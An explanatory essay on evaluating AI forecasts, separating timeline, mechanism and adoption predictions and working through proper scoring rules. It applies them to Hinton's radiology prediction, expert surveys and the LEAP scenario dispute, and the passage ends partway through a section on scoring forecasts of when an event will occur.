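# Evaluating AI Forecasts: Separate Scores for Timelines, Technical Mechanisms and Adoption

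## Three kinds of AI forecast and the basics of scoring

AI forecasts predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, by what technical means, and how much people will use them. They come from surveys of researchers, online platforms where people post probabilities, models that extrapolate trends in computing power, and essays and speeches by people in the field. Evaluating a forecast means comparing it with what happened, under a rule that everyone could have known beforehand. Most of the tools for this come from meteorology, where forecasters have long issued probabilities and checked them.

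AI forecasts are hard to check partly because a single remark often contains several predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data), said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Arvind Narayanan set the remark beside projections that radiology will grow for decades, and added that this did not seem to be because radiologists still beat AI at some identifiable skill. Hinton's remark contains a date, a method, and advice that makes sense only if hospitals replace doctors with software, and each could have turned out right or wrong separately.

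### Timeline, mechanism and adoption forecasts

A *timeline forecast* predicts when an AI system will first be able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it. For radiology it might read: "By the end of 2021, an AI system will detect pneumonia on chest X-rays as accurately as a practising radiologist."

A *mechanism forecast* predicts which technical approach will or will not produce a capability: "The first system to do this will be a neural network that learned from labelled scans, rather than a program of hand-written diagnostic rules."

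An *adoption forecast* predicts how much people will use, buy or rely on an AI technology by a given date: "By the end of 2026, software will give the first reading of half of all chest X-rays in US hospitals."

If a program of hand-written rules had matched the radiologists in 2020, the timeline forecast would have come true and the mechanism forecast would have failed. Many forecasting questions don't specify a method. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a question on the platform Manifold about whether an AI would get at least a bronze at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. If only the medal counts, the answer is the same whether a chatbot or a specialised theorem prover wins it, so a correct "yes" earns no credit for any theory of how machines would learn mathematics.

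A capability can also go largely unused after it becomes available. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up essay by Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, reports that almost a year after "thinking" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, which was a change in the product more than in what the models could do.

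The three kinds of forecast constrain each other a little. Nobody can adopt a system that does not exist, so a forecaster who gives 40% to a capability arriving by 2030 cannot sensibly give 60% to its wide use by then. Wide use is weaker evidence of capability than it looks, because hospitals can buy mediocre software and use it heavily even if it does not match a radiologist.

### Two staged frameworks, and where mechanism fits

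Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay behind the talk, separate AI methods, AI applications and AI adoption, and argue that these move on different timescales. They adapt three stages from the theory of how innovations spread: invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example from legal work. Building a new large language model counts as invention, turning that model into improved software for legal research counts as innovation, and diffusion is the spread of the software through most law firms. In his slides, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation. His measures are benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which measure how much a tool improves people's work) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.

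*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, divides AI progress differently, into three milestones. The first is capability existence, when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues apply these milestones to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045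 may both be correct.

A timeline forecast belongs to invention on one list and to capability existence on the other. Adoption forecasts are harder to place. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a feature almost overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan's slides put the share of US adults using generative AI at about 40%, but the share of work hours in which people use it at only 0.5–3.5%. RAND's last stage goes beyond adoption to its effects. A technology can be widely used and still do little for productivity, so a forecast about growth or jobs needs its own outcome and its own score.

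Neither list has a stage called mechanism, which makes sense because a mechanism is a claim about what carries a technology into a stage. Narayanan's slides put "methods" and "capabilities" in the same box. Sarma and colleagues treat mechanism separately from their stages, as a "crux", a question whose answer would change people's dates. They ask whether existing deep-learning architectures can reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether it will take fundamentally new approaches. They describe Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, as one of those who expect new approaches. He holds that language models of the current type cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he has proposed a different architecture. LeCun also said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond. That date is a separate forecast from his claim about mechanism.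 If a scaled-up language model reached human-level intelligence in 2031, his date would look good, but his mechanism forecast would have failed.

Some surveys already ask about these separately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the founding paper of a monthly survey, covers what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a later round of the survey, with questions about one mechanism, whether AI that improves AI development will set off an explosion of capabilities.

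| Kind | Typical evidence | Typical error | Natural unit of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Benchmark results, trends in computing power, expert surveys | Taking a high test score for the broader ability | A probability for each possible date |
| Mechanism | How developers built the system that succeeded, and which parts it needed | Claiming the method because the date came true | A probability for each rival approach, if the capability arrives |
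| Adoption | Usage surveys, sales, hours of use | Counting access or sign-ups as use | A share or amount on a fixed date, with a range |

### Making a forecast scorable

Scoring requires a *probability forecast* and a *resolution criterion*, both set before the outcome is known. A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1, or a spread of probability over many possible values, instead of a word like "likely" or "soon". A resolution criterion is the rule for which outcome makes the forecast true and who or what decides.

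The wording of the criterion can matter more than any difference in judgement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap in one place to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and in another to how the survey framed the question. The first explanation implies that respondents gave a timeline forecast and something close to an adoption forecast, while the second implies that they gave inconsistent answers to much the same question.

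Forecasting platforms that must resolve their questions need verifiable criteria, so they define AGI more narrowly. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes platform dates for AGI earlier than survey dates, because a narrower definition is easier to meet.

### The Brier score and the log score

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

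Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

Lower is better for both scores, and an evaluator averages each over many forecasts. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the Brier score to 1950 and the log score to 1952. They note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Some authors, including Paleka and colleagues, leave out the minus sign in the log score, so that higher is better, and it helps to check which convention a published number follows.

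Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI system would match radiologists on a fixed set of X-rays by a certain date, and a 70% chance that half of US hospitals would be using such a system by then. A system matched radiologists by that date, but the hospitals did not buy it.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, came true | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 |
| 70%, did not come true | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 |
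| 50%, either way | 0.25 | 0.69 |

On the hospitals, the forecaster scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. That alone does not make 70% a bad forecast. If such forecasts come true seven times in ten, their average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A fair number of questions must resolve before this difference can be distinguished from luck.

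The Brier and log scores differ at extreme probabilities. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but good forecasts on other questions can make up for it. The log score for the same forecast is infinite, so the average stays infinite however good the other forecasts are. The log score can also be used for a probability distribution over dates, by taking the probability density at the date the event occurred. Events that have not happened yet need further treatment.

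### Why honest reporting gives the best expected score

Both formulas are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. They are also *strictly proper*, because any other report has a worse expected score.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

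*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), does not depend on the reported probability *p*. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so an honest report, *p* = *q*, gives the lowest expected score, *q*(1 − *q*). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, states the same minimum. The expected log score, −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest at *p* = *q*.

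The table shows the score a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect from reporting different probabilities. The last column uses the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a rule that sounds just as reasonable.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
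| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome rewards the forecaster for stating the probability they believe. Without the square, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a related defect because it counts 51% and 99% the same. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, gives this as the reason to score the probabilities themselves.

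The guarantee covers only a forecaster who wants the best expected score, and some want to come first instead. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than to get each probability right. The guarantee also depends on correct resolutions. If judges sometimes record the wrong outcome, a forecaster can improve the expected log score by moving extreme probabilities toward the middle. A sloppy resolution criterion can therefore weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities, as well as making the record less accurate.

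### Calibration and baselines

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good forecasting takes more than calibration, though people often treat the two as the same. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five front-runners succeeded where it implied one in ten, but it is plainly more useful. It also gets better proper scores: its average Brier score works out to 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the first forecast, and its average log score to 0.032, against 0.056 (lower is better for both). Gneiting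 and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

A *baseline* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecast should beat to show skill. The crudest is to say 50% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. In AI, that baseline is often far too easy to beat. Suppose a set of benchmarks has a new record in nine years out of ten. A forecaster who always gives a new record a 70% chance will average 0.13, and a rule that always says 90% will average 0.09. Meteorologists express such comparisons as a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the forecaster's average divided by the baseline's. The same 70% forecasts have a skill score of +0.48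 against the 50% baseline and −0.44 against the 90% baseline.

Gneiting and Raftery add that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. Paleka and colleagues show how badly an average can mislead, using an example with 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups averages 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is modestly good at the toss-ups, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, gets a better average of about 0.10. An AI forecaster's record can easily be half long-shot capability dates and half close calls about adoption, and its overall average would then mostly reflect the close calls.

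## Turning a mixed prediction into separate questions with clear outcomes

People rarely state predictions about AI in a form that anyone can score. An evaluator has to rewrite them as questions, and how they do so can determine the score. Admirers of the forecaster will tend to choose easier versions than critics will. A fixed procedure doesn't remove that temptation, but it leaves a record of each choice, so other evaluators can see where they would have chosen differently.

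### The procedure

1. Copy the forecaster's original words, with the date and the occasion. Use a recording or a transcript if one exists, because later summaries tend to change the claim.
2. Mark each claim as a timeline, mechanism or adoption forecast. Advice and descriptions of the present get no mark, though advice often rests on a forecast that nobody stated.
3. Write down any probability the forecaster gave. If there is only a phrase such as "almost certainly", write down a range of numbers it could stand for, and label the range as the evaluator's.
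4. Note which claims depend on others.
5. For each claim, fix a threshold, a deadline, a source for the answer and a judge for unclear cases.
6. List whatever is still too vague to score, and leave it out of the score.

People evaluating an old prediction often already know the outcome, so the best safeguard is to write a lenient and a strict version of each question and report both results.

### Multiplying along a chain

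Suppose a forecaster predicts that by the end of 2029 a household robot will be able to clean a kitchen it has never seen, that a neural network trained mostly on videos of people will control it, and that one in ten US homes will own a cleaning robot by the end of 2033. The forecaster gives 0.4 to the capability by its date, 0.6 to the mechanism if the capability arrives, and 0.3 to the adoption figure if both of the others come true. The probability of the whole story is

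0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072

or about 7%. The remaining 93% covers three quite different ways of being wrong.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No such robot by the end of 2029 | 1 − 0.4 | 0.600 |
| The robot arrives, but a different method controls it | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.160 |
| The robot arrives by the expected method, but too few homes own one | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| All three claims come true | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.072 |

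The 0.6 and the 0.3 are *conditional forecasts*, which an evaluator scores only if their conditions come true. If no robot can clean the kitchen by the end of 2029, the forecaster gets a score for the date but not for the other two claims.

A single score for the whole story would hide this. A forecaster who gave the story a probability of 0.072 gets an excellent log score of 0.07 when it fails, whether the robot never arrived or arrived but didn't sell. When every part comes true, the log scores for the parts add up to the score for the whole story: 0.92 + 0.51 + 1.20 = 2.63, which is also −ln(0.072). Brier scores don't add up in this way.

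The forecaster's probability that a tenth of homes will own a cleaning robot is higher than 0.072, because homes could also buy robots that work by some other method. If the 0.3 holds for those too, they add 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048, for a total of 0.12, plus any chance that a robot arrives late and sells fast. An easy mistake is to multiply 0.4 and 0.6 by the overall 0.12 instead of the conditional 0.3. That gives 0.029, which is too low because it counts the risk of no robot twice.

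### What Hinton said in 2016

Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists is a good test of the procedure, because even its longer deadline has now passed. AuntMinnie's *AI will bring doctors and machines together in radiology* dates the remark to October 2016, and the podcast Data Skeptic places it at the conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on a website that teaches MRI, has a long transcript. Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, then said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that "within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", since it would get far more experience. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

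Small differences between transcripts can change what would make the prediction true. DOTmed, a trade site for medical equipment, has "a lot better" where the longer transcript has "better", so its version requires a bigger margin to come true. Quotations that stop before the mention of ten years also move the final deadline from 2026 to 2021.

Retellings changed the claim more. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported Hinton as saying that AI would make the specialty obsolete in five to ten years. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic remembered a prediction that the job would be obsolete by now. In June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton recalled predicting that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". The 2016 sentence is about how well software reads scans, but the later versions are about who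 does the work, so a timeline forecast had become an adoption forecast, even in Hinton's own memory. Hinton also recalled the occasion as a lecture at a hospital, but the economist Joshua Gans, who was there, places him on stage with the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio. In the transcript, Hinton mentions having said the same thing at a hospital before, which may explain the mix-up.

The transcript contains one explicit timeline forecast, with two dates, and one explicit mechanism forecast, that deep learning will be the method. The line about having plenty of radiologists describes 2016, and the most famous sentence is advice. Gans also distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his "prescription", and points out that the prescription depends on many things outside Hinton's expertise. But Gans then states the prediction as AI performing the diagnostic task and removing the need for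 human intervention, which is a stronger claim than "do better".

The adoption forecast behind Hinton's advice is that hospitals will soon need far fewer radiologists. He never stated it, but an evaluator can still score it, as long as they record it as an inference.

Hinton gave no numbers, so any probability range is the evaluator's estimate. "Completely obvious" sounds like 95% or more, but Hinton added that it might take ten years, so he can't have been 95% sure it would happen within five. A fair range for the five-year date might be 70% to 95%.

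### From better software to fewer radiologists

Testing the mechanism claim requires only that some system beat radiologists, so that there is a system whose workings can be examined. The inferred adoption claim requires much more. For better software to reduce the number of radiologists, hospitals must let it read scans without a doctor, reading scans must make up most of the job, and the number of scans must not grow enough to fill the time saved. Someone who is 95% sure the software will beat radiologists, and gives each of these three conditions a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a probability of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 12%.

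*AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) gives evidence on all three links. US regulators set a much higher bar for software that works without a physician than for software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists in three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that and the rest of the work grew in step with the number of scans, a 56% rise in scans would fill the working day again (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). Between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital images and radiologists became faster, imaging per insured American rose by 60%. The 56% figure is rough, because the 2012 study is old and radiologists who work remotely probably spend more of their day on images.

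In 2026, Hinton discussed two of the same links. He said that demand for scans is elastic, so cheaper reading leads to more scanning. He also said he had based his picture of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

Adoption can also run ahead of capability. Mousa describes how US regulators approved an earlier generation of mammogram software in 1998 and Medicare, the public health insurer, began paying radiologists extra to use it. By 2010 computers were helping to read about 74% of mammograms. Yet in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. An evaluator who used adoption to date the arrival of good mammogram software would have been badly wrong.

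### Checking the claims against the evidence

Hinton did not say which task deep learning would do better, so whether and when his prediction came true depends on the task an evaluator chooses. A lenient evaluator could require better performance on only one disease in one set of images. CheXNet, a deep-learning model released in 2017, met that threshold. According to Mousa, it detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. By this standard, Hinton's prediction came true four years early.

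A strict threshold would require a system to read the same range of scans as a general radiologist in an ordinary hospital. No system met it by October 2021. Even in 2025, Mousa reports, most radiology models looked for a single finding in one type of image, and a model's performance could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from another hospital. The threshold affects the score more than the probability does. If "completely obvious" meant 70%, the Brier score would be 0.09 on the lenient version and 0.49 on the strict one. If it meant 95%, the scores would be 0.0025 and 0.90.

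The strict version is harder to settle for the ten-year deadline, October 2026. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared doctors with general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These September 2025 results cover only "spot diagnosis", and the models are now more than a year old, so the results can't settle whether the prediction held for the systems of October 2026.

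Newer studies of specialised systems provide stronger evidence on narrower questions. Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two readers check each mammogram. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial is large and involves real patients, but it compares radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, while Hinton was comparing the software with the doctor.

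Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports an AUC of 89% for a cancer-detection model on outside data. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random scan with cancer above a random scan without it. A question about Hinton's claim should specify the difference in performance between the model and radiologists on the same scans, because the model's AUC alone doesn't show how it compares with them.

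The mechanism claim did well. CheXNet learned from more than 100,000 X-rays, as Hinton's reasoning would suggest. His reasoning also explains some of the gaps in the available tools, such as why developers have built fewer for scans that are too rare to supply many labelled examples.

The inferred adoption claim failed. APDR, the association of US radiology programme directors, counted 1,099 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2018, 1,139 in 2021 and 1,230 in 2025. Mousa gives 1,208 for 2025. The difference is mostly a small class of posts for doctors who already have some training. When those posts are included in the national matching programme's figures, published by AuntMinnie (2026), the two counts agree exactly for 2022 to 2024. The 2026 total is 1,239 without them and 1,268 with them. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports 1,478, because it includes interventional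 radiology, where doctors use imaging to guide procedures. It also reports fewer applicants, though programmes still filled 98% of the 1,239 posts. All these series rise, but whether the 2026 total passes a threshold of, for example, 1,250 posts depends on the source, so the question's criterion has to name one.

Employment and pay data support the same conclusion. According to The Decoder, the Mayo Clinic increased its radiologists from about 260 in 2016 to more than 400, while using over 250 AI models. Radiologists' average pay reached $520,000 in 2025, which Mousa puts at 48% above 2015. Some commonly cited evidence concerns a different job. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) sets his remark against a shortage of about 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors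 who interpret the images.

| Question | Kind | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model beats a panel of radiologists at finding one named disease on a test set | Timeline | October 2021 | True, in 2017 |
| One system reads a general radiologist's full range of scans at least as well | Timeline | October 2021 | False |
| The same | Timeline | October 2026 | Open until someone tests current systems |
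| The first system to pass the one-disease test uses deep learning | Mechanism | When a system passes | True |
| US programmes offer fewer diagnostic radiology posts than in 2018 (inferred from the advice) | Adoption | 2021 and 2026 | False both times |

This list leaves out Hinton's coyote comparison and some of his newer statements. He now expects AI to do nearly all the reading "in the end", which has no date. A reader in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposes a dated version, interpreting his earlier remark to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could completely replace radiologists if the law didn't require trained physicians. But "completely replace" is much stronger than "do better", and nobody can observe what hospitals would do under different laws. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could replace a great many radiologists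 right now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* responds that the technology isn't ready. Without an agreed test, this disagreement could continue indefinitely.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Hinton's remark was loose, but careful survey questions can go wrong too, as in the survey that produced the dates 2047 and 2116. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025), Grace, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some respondents got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers produced the 2047 date. Others got a question about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which produced the 2116 date. People usually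 call these dates medians. More precisely, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%.

Both questions are about timelines, and both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." They therefore don't support reading the 69 years as the time between inventing the machines and putting them to work, as Sarma and colleagues do in one of their two explanations. And since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able, or very nearly able, to do every occupation.

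Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022, but they list several possible causes. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so respondents had just been thinking about hard cases. Some may also have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption. The gap therefore can't be used to measure how long adoption takes, and a forecaster's answer to one question can't be used as an answer to the other.

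A second effect, that of question format, is easier to interpret because Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random. They asked half the respondents for the chance of each milestone by certain dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and the other half for the dates at which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% point was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally and say they don't know which is more accurate. An evaluator comparing two surveys should first check that both used the same format, because a difference in format alone could produce a gap of 17 years.

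Forecasts about feasibility can be hard to score even when feasibility is clearly defined. Grace and colleagues called a narrower task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it chose to. The question resolves as true when a lab publishes such a system, but if no lab does, the forecast may still have been right, and it would be hard to show that it was wrong. A scorable version would ask when someone first demonstrates the system.

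### Targets without a clear test

This problem is especially acute for AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) included a question about it in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the definition: a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody has a list of all those tasks, let alone results for people and machines on each of them. A footnote in the article also defines the target differently, as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95% of professionals in each of these occupations could meet the first definition but not the second.

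Aforecasting question can replace the broad target with a fixed test. The same survey asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anyone can check the answers against METR's published results, which can come quickly. The survey also asked for the longest task length a model would reach at that success rate by the end of 2026, and the median answers were between three and four hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. People who answered in the last three days could have known about this result, which is one reason to record the date of every answer. A fixed test is also narrow, since a model can manage long software tasks and still be poor at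 most office jobs.

Naming a judge lets a question keep its broad target. On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides how it resolves. A judge can deal with cases the criterion doesn't cover, and has to give only one answer. But forecasters are partly predicting the judge's taste and standards. The judge may also have money or a reputation at stake, or lose interest before the deadline.

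LEAP's AGI question uses the third method, a vote. It resolves as true if more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists. A vote depends less on any one person's quirks, but it makes the question about the panel's future opinions rather than about machines. The panel's membership may also change over the years, and its members have made forecasts of their own.

| Method | What forecasters predict | What can go wrong |
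|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | A published result | The test is narrower than the claim, or the organisation behind it changes or drops it |
| Named judge | One person's ruling | Bias, a conflict of interest, or a judge who is no longer available |
| Panel vote | The opinions of a future group | Panelists read the definition differently, or readers take vote shares for probabilities |

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

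The confusion of vote shares with probabilities arose over LEAP's first round, in 2025. The Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario falls between them. The Institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of progress.

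On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow". In its published results, the Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

Critics raised two objections to this in November 2025. First, respondents had to choose the nearest of three descriptions, and calling a description the nearest is a much weaker claim than saying it will come true. A world far short of cancer cures might still look more like "rapid" than "moderate". Second, the critics thought "slow" was very ambitious for a slowest option, and respondents could not answer "none of these".

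The second objection was that the answers were expected vote shares, not probabilities of an outcome. Somebody who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panelists could both expect an average share of 23% for "rapid" in 2030 but disagree about its chance of winning the vote. One is sure that opinion will split, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid", and so gives it no chance of winning. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will, and so gives it a 23% chance of winning.

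Converting a share into a probability requires knowing how uncertain the share is. Barnfield and colleagues (2025) make the same point about elections, where the conversion requires the variance of the vote-share estimates. If a forecaster expects a share of 45%, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the chance of a majority is about 31%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the chance is under 1%. The Institute had asked only for the shares.

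One of the report's authors, speaking personally and not for the Institute, accepted early on that the results needed the words "best matching", but defended the use of a panel. The author argued that some questions matter even though no statistic can settle them, and that a later vote by informed people gives forecasters something definite to predict, so the organisers can reward accuracy. The author cited earlier research on using a crowd's combined judgement in this way. Describing a handful of scenarios also keeps the survey short enough for people to answer carefully, and most of LEAP's other questions resolve in the ordinary way. The author added that even some of the Institute's staff found the scenario questions less convincing than the rest.

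This is a good defence of asking the question, because predicted shares are numbers that the organisers can score against the real vote in 2030. But it doesn't justify calling the shares probabilities, and by early December the Institute had changed the wording in the report and in its online announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

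The exchange also showed that people interpret the slow scenario very differently. The author said some panelists believed it had already happened, while one critic thought it came close to AGI. If readings differ this much in 2025, the 2030 vote will partly measure how people read the paragraph. The spring 2026 AGI question avoids the statistical half of the problem, because it asks directly for the probability that more than 50% of panelists will agree.

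### When the source disappears

A forecasting question with a clear threshold, a deadline and a public source can still become unanswerable if the publisher stops reporting the result. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for rating the danger of its models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. One category was persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do. Participants in a public survey of forecasts for 2025 predicted the highest rating OpenAI would report in each category by the end of the year. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories, saying it would handle those risks through other policies. There would therefore be no year-end persuasion rating to compare with the forecasts.

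The models' ability to persuade continued to develop after the ratings stopped. But the question was about a company's rating, which depends on the company's decision to issue one as well as on the model. An evaluator could still resolve the question by asking outside experts to apply the 2023 definitions, but this would replace the judge that forecasters had in mind. Cancelling the question is simpler, but it discards real forecasts and can distort the record if organisations tend to drop a measure just when its results become awkward.

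The question writer can choose between these in advance. In the criterion, they can name a second source and a person to apply the old definition, attach an archived copy of that definition, and say when the question becomes void. They can also give a separate probability that the source will still be available, which for a company's voluntary safety rating is often well below 100%.

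## Scoring a forecast of when something will happen

A question about when something will happen can have a clear criterion and a reliable source and still go unanswered for years. Evaluators then have to score forecasts before they know when, or whether, the event will happen. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while most of its patients are still alive. Their methods also work for AI forecasts, as long as the forecaster has given more than a single predicted year.

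### What a single year leaves out

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or a little sooner, and in October he named 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article gives no probability for any of these dates. He also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a different aim from dating AGI accurately.

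If AGI arrives in mid-2029, the December forecast's log score depends on how much probability "five to ten years" left for an arrival before that range, which the reported wording does not specify. A 10% chance, spread evenly over the five years before the range begins, gives mid-2029 a density of 0.02 per year and a score of −ln 0.02 = 3.91. A 25% chance, spread the same way, gives a density of 0.05 per year and a score of 3.00.

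"By 2030" is ambiguous because it could mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. Even "a 50% chance by the end of 2030" gives a probability for only one date. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, an evaluator can't tell how likely the forecaster thought it was to happen by then.

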